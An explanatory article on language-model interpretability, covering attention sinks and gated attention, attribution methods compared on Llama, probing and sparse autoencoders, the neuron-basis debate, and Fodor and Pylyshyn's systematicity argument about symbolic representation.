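Removing the first token can make a model's predictions much worse. When Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always at the start and then left it out, the model's average penalty per token rose from 2.69 to 7.56. But the model had never processed text without the marker, so the damage may not come from losing the sink alone. A model trained without a fixed marker formed sinks on whatever token came first and did about as well as the first model did with its marker. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the first token may be essential to a model even if many of the heads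 that attend to it are expendable.

Sinks also matter less in some other kinds of model, such as diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens and attend in both directions. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, their sinks move between steps, and masking the strongest ones causes only minor losses.

The best evidence that models can do without sinks comes from models that have another way to switch a head off. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's result by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the current position. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. In models with 15 billion parameters, trained from scratch, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention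 from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated model also predicted text slightly better and scored 60.8 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.8 for the model without the gate.

The gates helped most with very long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended the limit to 128,000 by adjusting the position encoding. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ordinary one scored 31.7, although they had been almost equal at 32,000 tokens before the adjustment. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt badly to the new position encoding but don't have a rigorous explanation.

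Sinks can also have more than one cause. Some researchers had linked them to massive activations, which are extremely large values in the residual stream. When Qiu and colleagues put the gate on the value vectors instead, the largest activations shrank from about 1,050 to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention. Adding gates to a finished model may be less effective than training with them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that adding gates to Qwen3 models by fine-tuning worked less well than a method that doesn't suppress sinks within attention directly.

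### Better measures of importance

The simplest improvement is to include the value. Kobayashi and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector after W_O has transformed it. In BERT, the marker that separates two passages had very large weights but contributed little, because its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest. In a German-to-English translation model, the same measure matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights did. But it covers only one layer and leaves out the vector's direction, so in the original "slept" example it wouldn't show that "dog" partly cancels "cat".

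Attention rollout deals with the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat a weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. Since each layer adds its result to the existing vector, they assume that half the information at a position comes from attention and half was already there:

A = ½W + ½I

Rollout averages each layer's table of attention weights, W, with the identity matrix, I, then multiplies the resulting tables together across layers. W is already averaged over heads, and I represents each position keeping its own information. For example, suppose "slept" gives "dog" a weight of 0.8 in layer 2, and "dog" gives "chased" a weight of 0.6 in layer 1. Averaging with I halves both weights, so this path adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the score of "chased" at "slept". Rollout sums over all such paths.

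Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and ranked the words by how much this changed the prediction. Raw attention weights in the first layer agreed with this ranking fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69. The correlation was around zero in the middle layers and 0.29 in the last layer, where rollout reached 0.71. But on a sentiment model, neither raw weights nor rollout had a correlation above 0.13 with gradients.

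Abnar and Zuidema's transformer had no causal mask. In a text generator, later positions can attend to earlier tokens but not the reverse, so rollout favours the start of the text. Abnar and Zuidema warn that researchers should correct for this first. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it counts the weight on a sink as if it carried information.

Gradient methods start from the output instead. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if a token's embedding changed slightly. It can be misleading when the output has levelled off, because a small change then has little effect even if the token matters. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one. Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each layer so that the total stays the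 same.

Ablating single tokens is the most direct way to measure their causal effect. But it requires a separate run for every token, and blanking a token may produce an input unlike anything in the training data.

### How the measures compare on current models

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) repeats the usual view that attention is simple but often unreliable, while gradients and ablation give stronger signals. A comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) complicates this view. The researchers ranked the tokens in each prompt with several methods, then tested each ranking in two ways. Blanking the top-ranked tokens should lower the probability of the right answer, and blanking all the others should preserve it. The scores below combine the two tests, and higher is better.

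| Method | Completing facts | Answering from a passage | Film-review sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Mean attention beat rollout and both gradient methods on all three tasks, and came close to the best score on the passage questions. On fact completion, rollout did worse than a random ranking. Jantsch and colleagues' own method performed best. It starts from the direction that raises the right answer's probability and traces that direction back through the values as well as the queries and keys.

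Jantsch and colleagues' test favored attention in one respect, because it excluded the usual first-token sink from the rankings. They left out special tokens in the fact-completion task and ranked only the tokens of the passage or review in the other two. Attention did best where the answer depended on a short span of text. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, it scored less than half as high as the best method.

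Other evidence favours methods that trace the output back through the whole network. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures by language models and altered the top-ranked tokens until the model got the answer right. Ranking the tokens with a form of relevance propagation designed for transformers corrected every failure and required altering about 1.7 tokens, while ranking them with plain gradients corrected 97% and required altering 3.7.

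*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models on yes-or-no questions and measured how closely the effects of deleting part of the prompt matched between models. This agreement fell from 0.45 for whole sentences to 0.17 for single words, while the similarity between the models' attention patterns hardly changed. Two models can therefore have similar attention patterns and still depend on different words, which is another reason for caution in using attention weights to judge which words matter.

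### When a weight is usable evidence

A weight is direct evidence of where a head read. Any further conclusion needs more support, and how much depends on the conclusion.

A researcher who wants to show that a model gives "were" a higher probability than "was" after "The boats by the bank" because of the word "boats" could start with a head at "bank" that has a weight of 0.6 on "boats". If the value vector at "boats" is short, the head may have little effect. If it is long, the researcher still has to check what information it carries, especially in a later layer, where the vector at "boats" may contain information from other tokens. The decisive test is to replace that head's value with the one from "The boat by the bank" and see whether the model's prediction shifts towards "was". Kamath and colleagues' account of "Aunt Sally" was convincing because it included an intervention of this kind.

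A low weight is weaker evidence about a word's importance than a high one. Information about "boats" could reach "bank" through another head, or through the word "by", even if the head under study gives "boats" no weight.

Average attention from the last token is a reasonable first guess for a quick ranking of the words in a prompt, provided that the researcher excludes attention sinks and the answer depends on a short span of text. If the ranking has to be right, the researcher can check it by deleting the top few words and running the model again, which takes little compute.

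## What do the vectors inside a model encode?

After a model has processed "The boats by the bank", its running vector at "bank" has to encode which word this is, that it means a riverside, that it is singular, and that the subject of the sentence is plural. Most accounts of how one vector can encode all of this start from vector addition.

### Adding concepts together

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each feature as a direction, and an activation vector x is roughly a sum of those directions:

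x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. The idea became popular in 2013 with word embeddings, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and then adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen".

Suppose that vectors had only two entries, with (1, 0) for "plural" and (0, 1) for "animal". Then "boats" would be (1, 0), "cat" would be (0, 1) and "cats" would be (1, 1). A later layer could check for a plural by taking the dot product with (1, 0), and the animal part wouldn't interfere, because the two directions are perpendicular. (A plain sum has no record of order, though, so "dog" plus "cat" is the same vector whichever animal did the chasing.)

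Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- Korean text: (1, 0)
- academic citation: (−0.5, 0.87)
- web request: (−0.5, −0.87)

For ordinary Korean text the vector is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with the Korean direction and −0.5 with each of the other two, so a network that treats negative results as zero recovers the Korean feature exactly. If the Korean text contains a citation, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with both the Korean and citation directions is 0.5. The network then detects the right two features, but at half strength. If all three features are present, they cancel out and the vector is (0, 0). Superposition therefore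 works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Real models use vectors with thousands of dimensions, and spaces that large contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions.

The hypothesis is stronger than the claim that probes can find directions for concepts. A probe that finds a direction for "elephant" shows that a later layer could read "elephant" from the vector, but not that "elephant" is one of the terms in the sum. The model might have added "animal", "large" and "grey", and a suitable direction would still pick out elephants.

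### Grammar in attention heads and vectors

Much of the early evidence about what models encode concerned grammar and came from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words. Linguists often draw a sentence as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The cat that chased the dog slept", "dog" depends on "chased" as its object, and "cat" depends on "slept" as its subject.

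Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, checked whether attention follows these links. They treated each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a ready-made classifier, taking the other word that got the most attention weight as the head's guess for any given word. For each type of link, they compared the best head with a rule that always picks the word at some fixed distance. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

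| Link | Best attention head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| "the" to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessor to what it possesses | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All links | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads were specialised, but no head came close to tracking a whole tree, and for some links the best head barely beat the rule. The specialised heads also didn't follow the linguists' conventions exactly. In a phrase like "the dog's bone", the best head for possessives linked the "'s" to "bone", but the linguists' labels link "dog" to "bone". This would make sense if the behaviour was a by-product of learning to fill in words.

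The heads did better together than individually. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that combined the attention weights of all the heads, in a mixture that depended on the two words in question. It found the right link for 77% of words, much better than the same classifier did with a BERT whose layers had random weights. However, *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, describes another analysis in which the attention between related words was close to what a head would give if it spread its attention evenly.

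Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the tree in BERT's vectors instead. In the example sentence, "dog" and "slept" are next to each other but three links apart in the tree (through "chased" and "cat"), while "cat" and "slept" are five words apart but directly linked. The structural probe learns one matrix, B, for all sentences, such that

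‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the two words at one layer. The distance is squared because of Pythagoras' theorem. If every link is a step of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, two words that are three links apart have a squared distance of 3. From the predicted distances alone, the probe recovered about 80% of the links in the standard-sized BERT, though not which word in each pair depended on the other.

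### Did the probe learn the grammar itself?

These probes were trained on thousands of labelled sentences, so a probe could do well by learning the task itself and using the model's vectors only to identify the words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that memorises that "walk" is a verb, without using information about the word's role in the sentence.

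*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always be labeled an adjective. The model can't have learned these labels, so any success at predicting them comes from the probe. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

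A probe that gets 97% of real word classes right and 92% of random ones right has a selectivity of only 5 points, which makes its 97% hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent model that came just before BERT, and found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective. Probes on one layer of ELMo were no more accurate than probes on a baseline of random vectors, but they were much more selective.

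However, selectivity depends on the choice of control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random labels make the task trivial and unlike natural language. A lookup table can solve it for every word in the training data, whereas in real grammar a word like "walk" can be a noun or a verb.

A control task also can't show whether the model uses the grammar that a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by erasing properties such as word class from BERT's vectors and measuring how much worse its predictions became. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much BERT depended on it.

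*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) applied a stricter test by altering the part of BERT's vectors that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. BERT's choice of verb form changed as predicted. The information was at the subject in the first layer, spread over several positions in the middle layers, and at the verb in the last layer. So at least one grammatical feature is encoded as a direction in the vectors and affects the output. This feature is much less than a complete parse tree, and the structural probe shows only that such a tree can be recovered from the vectors.

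### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the properties that a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without labels, by taking the sum in the linear representation hypothesis literally and trying to work out its terms. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out the method:

1. The researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and save its activation vectors from one place, such as one layer's MLP.
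2. An encoder converts each vector x into a list of feature strengths, usually far longer than x: f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c). W, b and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the vector from those strengths: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible. The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises using many features, and the researchers choose λ to set the balance.
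5. The researchers read the passages in which each feature is strongest, give it a name, and change its strength to see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

The penalty on strengths matters because many different sets of strengths usually give the same sum. In the three-feature example, the vector for Korean text with a citation is (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce it, but so do 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. The penalty is smaller for the first set, which is the true one here.

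Step 5 is a fairly independent check because the autoencoder's training doesn't use the vectors' effects on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They concluded that the typical feature was interpretable. They also concluded that several features they examined closely had specific causal effects and matched no single neuron. They left open whether models are composed of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

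The method also worked on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up in English, in another language or in a picture. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its usual maximum activation, the model claimed to be the bridge.

This looks like a discrete unit with a name, but the number of units depends on the size of the autoencoder. When Bricken and colleagues increased the number of features from 512 to 4,096, a single feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) became three more specific ones. They call this feature splitting. No size is obviously right, so researchers can't use an autoencoder to get a definitive list of a model's concepts.

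The rebuilt vectors also leave out a good deal. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the activations at one layer with the best autoencoder's version made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI reported about a tenth for an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Bushnaq adds that papers tend to hide the problem by reporting the loss (the average penalty per token) on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders, and their errors can add up.

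Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and probes can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" to human emotions because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. One possible reason random networks give similarly misleading results is that they preserve much of the structure already in text. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, unless the researcher also shows that a random network lacks it or that changing it has the expected effect.

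### Circles and hierarchies

A sparse autoencoder assumes that each feature is a single direction with a strength. The days of the week fit this poorly. If each day had its own unrelated direction, nothing in the vectors would put Monday next to Tuesday. If all seven were points along one line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. A circle solves both problems, but it needs two dimensions. With Monday as day 0, day k is at

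(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Adding days is then a rotation, so adding four days to Friday gives Tuesday without a special rule for the end of the week.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days and months by grouping related autoencoder features and plotting them together. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they changed the position on the circle inside the model, the answer changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than the weekday ring in Park and colleagues' plots of Llama's vectors, because here the models were using the circle to calculate.

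The circle is compatible with part of the linear representation hypothesis. An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, and argues that the second is the important one. A model can still add a point on a circle to its other features, and most existing methods would need only small changes. But the circle complicates the idea of separate units, because each day is a distinct, named point, while the calculation depends on the shape the points form together.

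In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Kiho Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that a model should be able to change one concept without disturbing another, such as making "animal" more likely than "plant" without affecting whether a mammal is more likely than a bird. They proved that, under their assumptions, the direction for "animal" must be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "bird". In effect, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals. Categories at the same level form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

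Estimates for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary organised by category, largely agreed with this in Gemma and Llama 3 models. The study measured the vectors that models use to score possible next tokens, so it shows how a model's vocabulary is organised, not whether the model reasons through the hierarchy. The shapes may also reflect little more than which words appear together in the training data. Still, they offer one explanation for feature splitting. If "mammal" is "animal" plus something, a small autoencoder might use one feature for all animals and a larger one might give mammals a separate feature, without either being wrong.

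### Are neurons the units after all?

Neurons, the individual hidden units of the MLPs, were the obvious candidates for discrete units. Each neuron computes one number from the vector at the current position. The MLP multiplies that number by the neuron's own vector, which is the same for every text, and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP's contribution is therefore a weighted sum of fixed directions.

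Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, responding to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model stores extra features in overlapping directions, but their paper also shows that a neuron can be polysemantic without it. For example, suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron turns on for just one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average penalty of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and turns on for two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average penalty falls to ln 2 ≈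 0.69.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped to find the original example in 2019, in which an image model appeared to spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons. He now reports that no later part of that model reads the combination. He also attributes the many unreadable neurons in the model's last layer to ordinary design flaws. In a model with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

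Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations as separate neurons. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that begin to detect related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

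If this is right, models have nameable units, and researchers can find them without a second network. But the units are not sharply defined. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job is a matter of judgement. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on where one sets such thresholds.

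Two other papers support parts of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

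In a reply soon afterwards, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Counting an additional expert that processes every token raised the share in Goodfire's own test model from 7.8% to about 18%. These measurements don't test whether each neuron has one function, which inneratom-ai plans to study next.

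The Anthropic work from November 2026 shifted the focus from what activates a neuron to what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has a single, easily named function.

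Shone and Dunlap also report that a neuron's output vector means roughly the same thing across most layers. They interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, which averages over many positions in many texts to estimate how a vector at a middle layer tends to affect the model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions add noise to this average, so the accuracy of the 1% figure depends on the accuracy of the lens.

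Facts were spread across more neurons than words were. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact. This evidence suggests that a model may well have a nameable unit for "John", but probably not one for the statement that John wrote the fourth Gospel.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term goal of breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey gives mostly practical reasons, such as the need to investigate current models' misbehaviour and monitor reasoning they don't write down.

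This doesn't contradict Cammarata or Shone and Dunlap, because a model could have units that are easy to name and still be very hard to explain. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to process a single token, a perfect label for each still wouldn't explain how they work together to produce the next word.

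## What would make a vector representation symbolic?

A neuron that promotes the word "John" is a unit with a name, but it is a symbol only if the model can also use it in different structures, so that "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have the same parts in different arrangements.

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) illustrates the difference with two machines that both infer A from "A and B". One is a small neural network in which activating a node labelled "A and B" activates another node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "P and Q", it writes P.

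On the tape, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A". In the network, the nodes with those labels are connected, but neither is part of the other. The labels are only for the reader of the diagram, so swapping them would not change what the network does. Changing the symbols on the tape, however, would change what the tape machine does.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system "classical" if its complex representations consist of meaningful parts and its processes respond to how those parts are arranged. These two conditions are hard to test on a language model as stated, so it helps to divide them into five narrower ones.

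| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete, reusable units | A vector for "cat" taken from one sentence works as "cat" in others | "Cat" needs a different vector in every context |
| Roles independent of fillers | The model marks "cat" and "dog" as subjects in the same way | "Cat as subject" and "dog as subject" have nothing in common |
| Complex representations built from parts | Replacing the part for "cat" changes only what depends on it | Changing one word requires an entirely new vector |
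| Operations sensitive to structure | One mechanism handles every sentence of the same form | Sentences that differ only in content need separate mechanisms |
| Variables that can take any value | The mechanism also works for made-up words | It works only for words that were common in that position in training |

**Discrete units** are possible in a network, even though it computes with continuous numbers. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, shows why with the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Raising its input from −0.5 to 0.5 raises its output from 0.38 to 0.62, but going from 6 to 7 changes the output by less than 0.002. If a network keeps the inputs far from zero, the function therefore acts almost like an on-off switch.

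Whether units are reusable is a separate question. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky suggested that a network would represent "coffee" differently in "can with coffee" and "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn object that similar meanings aren't enough for reasoning. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, but if "slower than" means something different each time, it doesn't follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris. Some variation in how a language model represents a word would be harmless as long as later layers treated all the versions alike.

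**Independent roles** rule out a network that represents "John loves the girl" with just one unit for "John as lover" and another for "the girl as loved". If these units have no internal structure, "John as lover" is no more closely related to "John as loved" than to any other unit.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by fitting a formula that predicts a network's vectors by combining one vector for each filler with one for each role. They left some pairs out of the fitting, such as the letter C in third position, then tested the formula on sequences containing those pairs. If the network represented every pair as an unrelated unit, the formula could at best place the letters from the familiar pairs correctly and order the rest at random. With n left-out pairs in a sequence, a random order is correct with probability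 1/n!, which is 1 in 6 for three pairs.

The formula did much better than this for most of the networks and tasks. Exceptions included arithmetic in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. McCoy and colleagues checked the test on networks that they knew had or lacked independent roles, and it distinguished the two. However, they withheld the pairs from the formula but not from the networks' training. The result therefore shows that networks represent combinations systematically, but not that they can handle combinations that were absent from their training.

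Each part of a symbolic representation has to mean something. Spreading a representation over thousands of numbers doesn't give it such parts, because the individual numbers may not stand for anything. Vector addition also makes parts hard to identify, because different sets of parts can have the same sum. A researcher therefore has to show that the rest of the network processes the vector as a combination of the proposed parts. One way is to subtract one part, add another and check that the output changes only where it should.

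**Structure-sensitive operations** have to use the representation's structure. A representation that a probe can find but the model doesn't use is "inert" and fails this condition. The operations should also be general. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that one could build a network that infers one part, P, from statements with three or five parts joined by "and", but not from those with two, four or six. A machine with a single operation for all such statements wouldn't have these gaps.

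The model doesn't need to contain an explicit rule, though, because a classical machine can have its whole program wired in. Only the expressions it works on have to be explicit. So an induction head could meet this condition even though no vector in the model represents the rule "copy whatever came next last time".

**Variables** make such an operation general. In "from P and Q, infer P", P can stand for "A" or for something longer, like "A or B or C". Nobody can test every value, so the best evidence that an operation is general comes from values that training is unlikely to have covered. Induction heads provide this kind of evidence because they work on random tokens. The "Aunt Sally" circuit is a less clear case because it relied partly on features for particular kinds of name.

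### Trying the conditions on hard cases

A lookup table of whole sentences, like a traveller's phrase book, can give correct answers without meeting these conditions. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. The only reusable units are entire sentences. Deleting an entry would remove only that sentence, whereas deleting the unit for "cat" from a symbolic system would disrupt every sentence about cats.

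A network that memorises a grammar's outputs is much the same thing, but harder to recognise. Suppose a grammar has ten nouns and five verbs, and allows any sentence of the form noun, verb, noun. It produces 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 sentences, and a network that memorised them all would match the grammar perfectly. Adding one noun raises the total to 605. A system with a general rule has to learn only the new word, but the memorising network has to learn 105 new sentences. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to test new combinations or look inside the network.

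The word2vec analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving roughly "queen", are a more difficult case. The difference between "woman" and "man" looks like a reusable part. But as McCoy and colleagues point out, word2vec is a lookup table with one vector per word, and nothing in its design forces related words to have related vectors. If the training data had left out "queen", its vector would not have ended up where the analogy predicts. Later researchers have also questioned how well the analogies hold. Even if they hold perfectly, the researcher does the adding and subtracting, and the vectors contain no roles or variables. The analogies are therefore evidence of structure in a vocabulary, which is much less than a symbol system.

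A Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, clearly meets all five conditions. It breaks an expression into nested parts, and a function that doubles x does the same thing whether x is 3 or 4,000. Yet the chip it runs on is a network of switches with continuously varying voltages. Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same point about the VAX, a computer of their time. So being made of vectors and matrix multiplications doesn't count against a language model's being symbolic, because a description in terms of symbols may still be true at a higher level.

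None of these conditions requires a symbol to refer to anything in the world. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) distinguishes symbols in the semantic sense, which refer to external objects, from symbols in the syntactic sense, which a system manipulates according to their form. A Python program can manipulate a variable called "cat" that has no connection to cats. Conversely, a thermometer's reading depends reliably on the temperature, but the reading has no parts, roles or variables. Evidence that a language model has symbolic structure therefore doesn't show whether its words refer to anything, a question philosophers call the problem of grounding.

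### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to show that neural networks were the wrong theory of the human mind. Their main argument has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Only constituent structure explains this. The two thoughts go together because they consist of the same parts.
3. Neural networks either lack constituent structure or merely implement a classical system that has it.

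If all three are true, networks are at best an account of the mind's hardware.

An older argument relied on productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two advocates of neural networks, doubted that this ability was essential to human thought, because people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow other sentences with repeated embedding, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. Systematicity gave them a safer premise, because a few short sentences can illustrate it.

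They also extended the first premise to animals. They thought it would be strange if an animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. Critics have replied that people are less systematic than this suggests. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give the example that people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. It interferes with language models' judgements too. But this failure is much milder than understanding "John loves the girl" and not "the girl loves John", so it weakens the premise without refuting it.

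The obvious reply to the second premise is that an engineer could give a network a node for "the girl loves John" whenever it has one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that this is possible, but object that it wouldn't explain why minds always turn out that way. They add that the only mechanism then known to produce such systematicity was classical.

Systematicity may instead come from training. According to Griffiths and colleagues, neither new architectures alone nor training on perfectly systematic data made networks systematic enough. But networks became more systematic through meta-learning, which means practising on many small learning problems, in this case ones that require combining familiar parts in new ways.

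Whether this refutes the second premise depends on what training produces inside the network. If trained networks are systematic because they have developed constituent structure, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about the explanation and wrong to assume that the structure had to be built in. They would still object that in a classical system, systematicity follows from the design, whereas a trained network could have gaps that nobody has found yet.

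The third premise attracted objections early on. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that many network researchers were already trying to build structured representations, so the presence of structure couldn't be the main disagreement. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks that researchers had proposed as answers to the challenge, but says it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

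McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* describes the challenge to network theories as a dilemma. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, but one that explains it by implementing a "language of thought" (mental representations structured like sentences) isn't an alternative to the classical theory. To escape the dilemma, a network would need enough structure to be systematic without being an exact copy of a classical system.

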